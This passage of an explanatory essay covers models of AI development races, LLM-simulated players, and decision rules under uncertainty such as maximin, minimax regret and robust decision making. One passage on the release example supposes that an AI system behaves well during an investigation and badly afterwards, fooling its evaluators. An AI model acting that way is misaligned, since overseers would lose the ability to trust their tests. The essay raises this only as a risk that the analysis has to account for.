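The researchers had not planned to test for the strongest pattern they found. Once they allowed for the state of the race, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent had chosen it. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

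These results are a reason to doubt models in which a small change in risk switches everyone from racing to restraint. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, which have far more at stake than £2 and plenty of time to analyse their options. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a shared catastrophe. It also didn't test the effect of information, because everyone could see their opponent's progress. A simple way to test this would be to hide that progress from half of the pairs.

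### Simulating the players

Researchers could also study races by having language models play the companies, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Pham and colleagues tried this with seven models in the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so the outcome of a simulated race depends heavily on which model plays.

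Choosing the model whose rate of Unsafe play is closest to people's wouldn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost the same as people. But the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did, while GPT-5.4-nano's choices had no single strong predictor. A policy that stopped one company from provoking another might therefore work on people and fail in the simulation.

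Pham and colleagues also checked whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. When the researchers displayed the immediate consequences of each choice, the model's rate of choosing Unsafe rose from 52% to 61%, even though the rules hadn't changed. The researchers call their findings exploratory, and newer models may follow the game better. A simulation still needs this kind of check before its results count as evidence about strategy.

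### What agreement between models is worth

A critic of this kind of modelling objected in 2013 that the modeller fixes the answer by choosing which factors to include. The finding that information is dangerous partly supports this objection. Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach, but their equations include neither trust nor agreements, so openness can't help in the model in the way its supporters usually expect.

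But choosing the factors doesn't always make the answer obvious. Few people would have guessed from the factors that learning about a rival raises the risk at one level of enmity and lowers it at another. Emery-Xu and colleagues then changed one assumption and found that openness usually helps. Because the first model was explicit, they could identify that assumption and replace it.

A common reply to the objection is that a finding deserves more trust when several differently built models share it, because a result that depends on an arbitrary assumption should disappear in models without that assumption. This reasoning is sound only if the models don't share the assumption in doubt. Emery-Xu and colleagues built their model as a generalisation of the 2013 model and proved that the two agree when the better performer always wins. That agreement is a useful check on the mathematics, but not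 additional evidence about the world.

Some findings that seem obvious do not hold in every model. Armstrong and colleagues find, in all three information conditions, that a race is more dangerous when each side has more to lose from the other's success. In the game by Fudenberg and Koh, the nearest equivalent to this enmity is β, the rate at which a rival's progress cuts a firm's profit. If the hazard is constant, raising β from 1 to 1.5 in the earlier illustration lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.25. Racing together is less profitable when each firm's progress hurts the other more, so the firms have more reason to slow down together, which teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues have no way to do.

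Even within one model, extra competitors can raise or lower the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27% if teams know each other's capabilities. If teams know only their own, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak.

One finding that does hold more widely is that a race is usually safer when competitors gain less by cutting corners. The risk falls as µ rises in the 2013 model. It generally falls as races become less decisive in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, and the labs in Gan's model slow down when finishing early helps them less in winning the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lower α similarly reduces both limits when the hazard is constant.

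These models differ in their players, timing and sources of danger, so none of those details alone can be producing the result. But they all assume that players respond to payoffs, and that assumption almost guarantees the result. In the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cut the expected reward for always being Unsafe against a Safe rival by three quarters, but people's behaviour hardly changed. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the assumption. The direction of the effect is probably right for companies that analyse their choices carefully, but its size is much less certain.

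When models disagree, evidence about the assumption that divides them can help. If they disagree about the effect of information, researchers can study how long companies keep new AI systems to themselves, how quickly rivals notice and react, and whether a small lead is ever enough to end the race. Researchers can measure the first two during the race.

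## Choosing when a range of numbers remains

A company can't always put off a decision until researchers agree about the risk. Suppose the company in the release-or-wait example has run every test it can, and its experts still think the release risk could be 1% or 10%. Releasing is then worth 8.9 if the risk is 1% and −1 if it is 10%, while waiting is worth 4.94 in both cases.

### Why the average can be enough

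The orthodox reply is that the company should give each possibility a probability and act on the mean. If it thinks there is a 78% chance that the risk is 1% and a 22% chance that it is 10%, the mean risk is 3%. The earlier formula for the value of releasing, 10 − 110p, is a straight line, so the company gets the same answer whether it averages the two results or puts the mean risk into the formula:

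0.78 × 8.9 + 0.22 × (−1) ≈ 10 − 110 × 0.03 = 6.7

This is more than 4.94, so the company should release. A company certain that the risk was exactly 3% would make the same calculation and the same choice, so a wide range alone is no reason to distrust the recommendation.

A critic may object that the 78% and 22% have no better support than the original risk estimates. Defenders of expected utility answer that the company can't avoid taking a position. Releasing is better than waiting if the chance of the 10% risk is below 40%, and worse if it is above, so either choice implies a view about which side the chance is on. That is true, but it doesn't help a company that can only place the chance somewhere between 10% and 70%.

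### When the average isn't enough

The standard reply assumes a single decision-maker, fixed options and a result that changes in a straight line with the uncertain input. As with the inspection factors, using averages gives the wrong answer when a model multiplies inputs that tend to be high together. Suppose a disaster would cost 40 if the release risk is 1% but 310 if it is 10%. The average loss is still 100 and the average risk is still 3%, so using those averages would again value releasing at 6.7, but the correct value is 2.5. Waiting, which leaves a 1% risk in either case, is still worth 4.94 and is now the better choice.

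Uncertainty can also make a plan safer than the average risk suggests. If the company plans ten releases that each carry a 3% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 26%. If all ten carry the same unknown risk, with a 78% chance that it is 1% and a 22% chance that it is 10%, the average is still about 3%, but the chance of at least one disaster is only 22%. It is lower because much of the risk falls in cases where several releases would have gone wrong, and the first disaster ends the plan.

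In a game, a small change in an input can also change what the players do. In the two-company version of the example, both companies release at a risk of 4.5%, and each can expect 0.32. At 4.7%, it becomes an equilibrium for both to wait, and each can expect 3.89 if they do. A slightly more dangerous technology can therefore leave both companies better off.

This matters to a regulator who knows less than the companies. Suppose the regulator thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, while the companies know which it is and wait whenever mutual waiting is an equilibrium. If the regulator calculates with the mean risk of 4%, the result is that both companies release and get 1.38 each. But they would actually get 5.64 each at a 2% risk and 3.89 at a 6% risk, an average of 4.77. The labs in Gan's model make a similar jump when the contest sensitivity doubles.

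### What it is worth to find out

The mean is also not enough if the company can learn more before it acts. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the release risk is 1% or 10%. If it is 1%, the company would release, as it was going to do anyway. If it is 10%, the company would wait and get 4.94 instead of −1, a gain of 5.94. The chance of this is 22%, so the test is worth

0.22 × 5.94 ≈ 1.3

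This is the value of information, the most that the company should pay for the test. The same test is worth nothing to a company that already knows the risk is 3%, although both companies have the same mean risk estimate. The test is also worth nothing if the risk can only be 1% or 4%, because the company would release in either case.

Real tests make mistakes. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous systems but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the safer ones, its value falls to about 0.75. Experience is an even worse test, because after ten releases without a disaster, the company's probability that the risk is 10% would fall only from 22% to about 10%, and those releases would have exposed everyone to the danger ten times.

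In a race, a test that delays the release by several months will lose the developer more than 1.3 if a rival takes enough of the market in the meantime. Free information can't lower the expected utility of a single decision-maker who uses it properly, but it can harm rivals, as it does in some cases in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### Choosing without probabilities

Some decision rules don't require a probability for the 1% and 10% cases. Under maximin, the company picks the option whose lowest value across the cases is highest. Minimax regret uses each option's regret, which is how far the option falls short of the best one in a given case. The company picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

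| | Risk is 1% | Risk is 10% | Lowest value | Largest regret | Value at mean risk of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 8.9 | −1 | −1 | 5.94 | 6.7 |
| **Wait** | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.96 | 4.94 |

Under either rule the company waits, while under expected utility with a mean risk of 3% it releases.

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the risk was 10%, the company would still wait, and would almost certainly give up 3.96. Defenders reply that maximin is only for people who have no idea whether that chance is one in a million or one in two. But the company still has to decide which cases to count as possible. It would release if the highest risk on its list were 4.5%, and wait if somebody persuaded it to add 5%. It also has to compare expected utilities instead of final outcomes, because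 a disaster with a loss of 100 could follow either option.

Minimax regret accounts for what the company could gain as well as what it could lose, but an option that the company would never choose can change its decision. Suppose it could also release the system without any limits on use, which would be worth 12 if the risk is 1% and −10 if it is 10%. The largest regret from waiting would rise from 3.96 to 7.06, because the company could miss out on the 12. The largest regret would stay at 5.94 for an ordinary release and would be 14.94 for an unlimited one. The company would therefore switch from waiting to an ordinary release.

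*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, lists other faults that the statistician L. J. Savage recognised in the rule. When a group uses it, a view counts the same whether one member holds it or twenty do, and members can change the result by lying about their expectations. Savage recommended it only as a practical rule for people who are vague about the probabilities but sure that some option's largest loss would be acceptably small. That condition may hold for a company that can wait a few months, but it is much harder to meet in a race where every option carries some risk of catastrophe.

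In a race, maximin, the most cautious-sounding rule, can favour the more dangerous action. At the 8% risk in the two-company table, a company that waits does worst when its rival releases. It gets −8.92 then, but would get −6.90 by releasing too, so under maximin both companies release. Under minimax regret both wait, because the most a company could miss out on is 3.70 if it releases and 2.02 if it waits.

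### Choosing with a range of probabilities

The company may know too little to give one probability for the 10% risk but enough to give a range. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, developed a rule for this situation. The decision-maker has a set C of probability distributions. For each option f, it calculates the expected utility under every distribution P in the set and takes the lowest:

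V(f) = min EU(f, P), over all P in C

It then picks the option with the highest V. If q is the probability that the release risk is 10%, releasing is worth 8.9 − 9.9q. A company that puts q between 10% and 30% values releasing at 5.93 and releases. A company that puts q between 10% and 60% values releasing at 2.96 and waits. The rule is the same as maximin if the range runs from 0% to 100%, and the same as expected utility if the range is a single number.

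Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for expected utility. One condition for expected utility is that mixing the same third option into two others never changes which of them is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option gives the same result whatever happens. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a mix of them at least as good as either one. Except in trivial cases, preferences that meet all the conditions determine the set of probabilities.

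The range is hard to choose. The company releases if the top of its range for q is 39% and waits if it is 41%, so it must be confident about the upper limit rather than the mean. Farber doubts that officials can set limits any better than they can make estimates, and that doubt applies here too.

A stricter rule, which *Objective and Subjective Rationality* attributes to Bewley, is to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set. With q between 10% and 60%, the company then can't rank releasing against waiting. With wide enough ranges, a person could be unable to rank almost any two actions. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 forum post defending precise probabilities, sets aside an argument that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action to another, because that argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

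### Elga's two bets

The post takes its title from a paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would always have precise probabilities. He imagines two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| **Bet B** | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
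| **Both bets** | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone offers a person bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. The person knows both offers are coming, learns nothing about H between them, and cares only about money. Refusing both is a mistake, because accepting both would bring in a certain $5. A person with a single probability for H never makes this mistake. Bet A is attractive if the probability is below 60%, and bet B is attractive if it is above 40%, so at least one bet is always attractive.

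Now suppose the person puts the probability of H between 10% and 80%. The expected value could be as low as −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a person who judges each bet separately refuses both.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this. The person could use the midpoint of the range, 45%, but would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as precise as the single probability the range was supposed to replace. The person could narrow the range to between 60% and 80% after refusing bet A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. Or the person could plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. Elga answers that the possible winnings from bet B are the same whether or not anyone offered bet A first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

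But someone using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can avoid the mistake by looking ahead. After accepting bet A, the person would accept bet B too, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while bet A alone could be worth −$5. After refusing bet A, the person would also refuse bet B and get nothing. Since $5 is better than nothing, the person accepts bet A and then bet B. Bewley's stricter rule offers less protection, because the person may refuse bet A while intending to accept bet B, and the rule then allows refusing bet B too.

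Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga did not prove his case.

Even if Elga is right, governments will have to work with ranges. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different precise probabilities, so perfectly rational ministers could still disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10%. He also accepts that a rule like Gilboa and Schmeidler's might suit people who are not perfectly rational, and no one who makes decisions about AI will be perfectly rational.

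### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts with the policies instead of the probabilities. The analyst looks for a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Lempert and colleagues describe a process that alternates between computer searches and human judgement. Its main steps are:

1. List the uncertain inputs, the available policies and the measures of success, and write equations that connect them.
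2. Run each policy with many different sets of inputs, and calculate its regret in each.
3. Pick a policy with low regret in most futures, and search for futures where it fails.
4. Revise the policy or invent a new one to deal with the failures, then run everything again.
5. When revising stops helping, calculate how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another policy to be better.

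In the release example, suppose the release risk is 1%, 4% or 10% and the loss from a disaster is 30, 100 or 300, which gives nine futures. Releasing is better in six of them and waiting in three. But the regret from releasing reaches 23.94 when both inputs are at their highest, while the regret from waiting never exceeds 3.96. Neither policy is very satisfactory, so the company adds a third, which is to pay 0.5 for an investigation that shows which option is better and then choose that option.

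| Policy | Futures with a regret above 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 3 of 9 | 23.94 |
| **Wait** | 4 of 9 | 3.96 |
| **Investigate first** | 0 of 9 | 0.5 |

The next step is to look for conditions under which the new policy would fail. For instance, the system might behave well during the investigation and badly afterwards. If the investigation's results always supported releasing, the company would release in all nine futures, and its regret could exceed 24. If the nine futures are equally likely and the chance of such a misleading result is below about 32%, investigating first still has a lower average regret than waiting.

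This analysis again relies on probabilities, both in the 32% and in the assumption that the futures are equally likely. But the company now has a better policy than either of the original two, and it knows that its choice depends on whether the system could fool the investigators. Researchers can study that question more easily than the chance of a catastrophe.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on a much larger problem, how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century, using a model with 43 inputs. They first tried policies that speed up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a fixed amount, and found that all of them failed in some futures. They then tried policies with milestones for reducing pollution, and finally one called Safety Valve, which relaxes the milestones if they prove too costly.

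Safety Valve's regret was above 2% in 51 of the 2,278 futures tested. In those 51, the best alternative was a policy that enforced its milestones whatever the cost. This alternative would be the better choice overall only if each of the 51 futures were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would make their combined probability about 19%.

The 51 failures make up about 2% of the futures tested, but this doesn't mean Safety Valve has a 2% chance of failing. The share depends on the ranges the researchers drew the inputs from, and wider ranges could have produced more failures or fewer.

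Lempert and colleagues also asked a panel of experts to suggest surprises, and represented them by changing the model's equations. When they allowed for a sudden technological advance, the failing futures had to be only about five times as likely as the others, a combined probability of roughly 12%. The method can therefore test structural uncertainty, but only the kinds that somebody thinks of. The researchers didn't offer their results as policy advice, because the model was too simple and omitted important policies such as investment in education.

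A race creates a further difficulty because rivals respond to the policy as well as to events. Safety Valve relaxes its milestones when they become too expensive to meet. A treaty that let a country resume racing whenever pausing became too expensive would give its rival a reason to doubt that the pause would last. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that inflexibility sometimes helps, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. An analyst of AI races would have to include the rival's reaction in every run of the model.

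A policy that is robust for one country may not be robust for another. Lempert and colleagues note that leaders dissatisfied with their position may care most about the few futures where they could gain a great deal. A country losing an AI race might therefore reject a pause, even if the pause had low regret for the leading country in most futures.

### Few applications to AI policy

Full applications of robust decision making to AI policy seem to be rare or non-existent. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* (2026) proposes that AI policy think tanks use the method to test their plans against tens of thousands of scenarios, and its author was "not aware of anyone doing this". It also recommends deciding in advance which signs would trigger a change of plan, but warns that when governments and companies keep their progress secret, these signs may appear only when it is already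 time to act. Another risk it raises is that if several think tanks used versions of the same model, their plans might all fail in the same futures.

Other recent work shares some of the method's aims. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends rules that governments can introduce early and adjust quickly as conditions change. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster whatever course AI development takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their argument describes what a robust policy should achieve, but showing whether a particular policy achieves it would require a systematic search for failures.

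Some groups test policies without running a model. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and says that many proposals run into trouble at this stage. A story can reveal a missing step that would be hidden in a model's equations. But Lempert and colleagues point out that any small set of scenarios is somewhat arbitrary, so a proposal that works in one story could still fail in many others.

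Girven reports that a RAND team has run 52 two-hour crisis exercises, each using one of nine scenarios about advanced AI. Like the Intelligence Rising games, these can give a modeller policies and surprises to test, but 52 sessions can't cover many combinations of inputs.

Race modellers have already done part of the work. Gan's reruns, for example, show that the common rule for labs works much less well when a foreign rival limits the delay. The next step would be to revise the rule, perhaps by letting the labs speed up only when the rival gets close. Modellers would then search for futures in which the revised rule fails, including ones where the rival speeds up in response.
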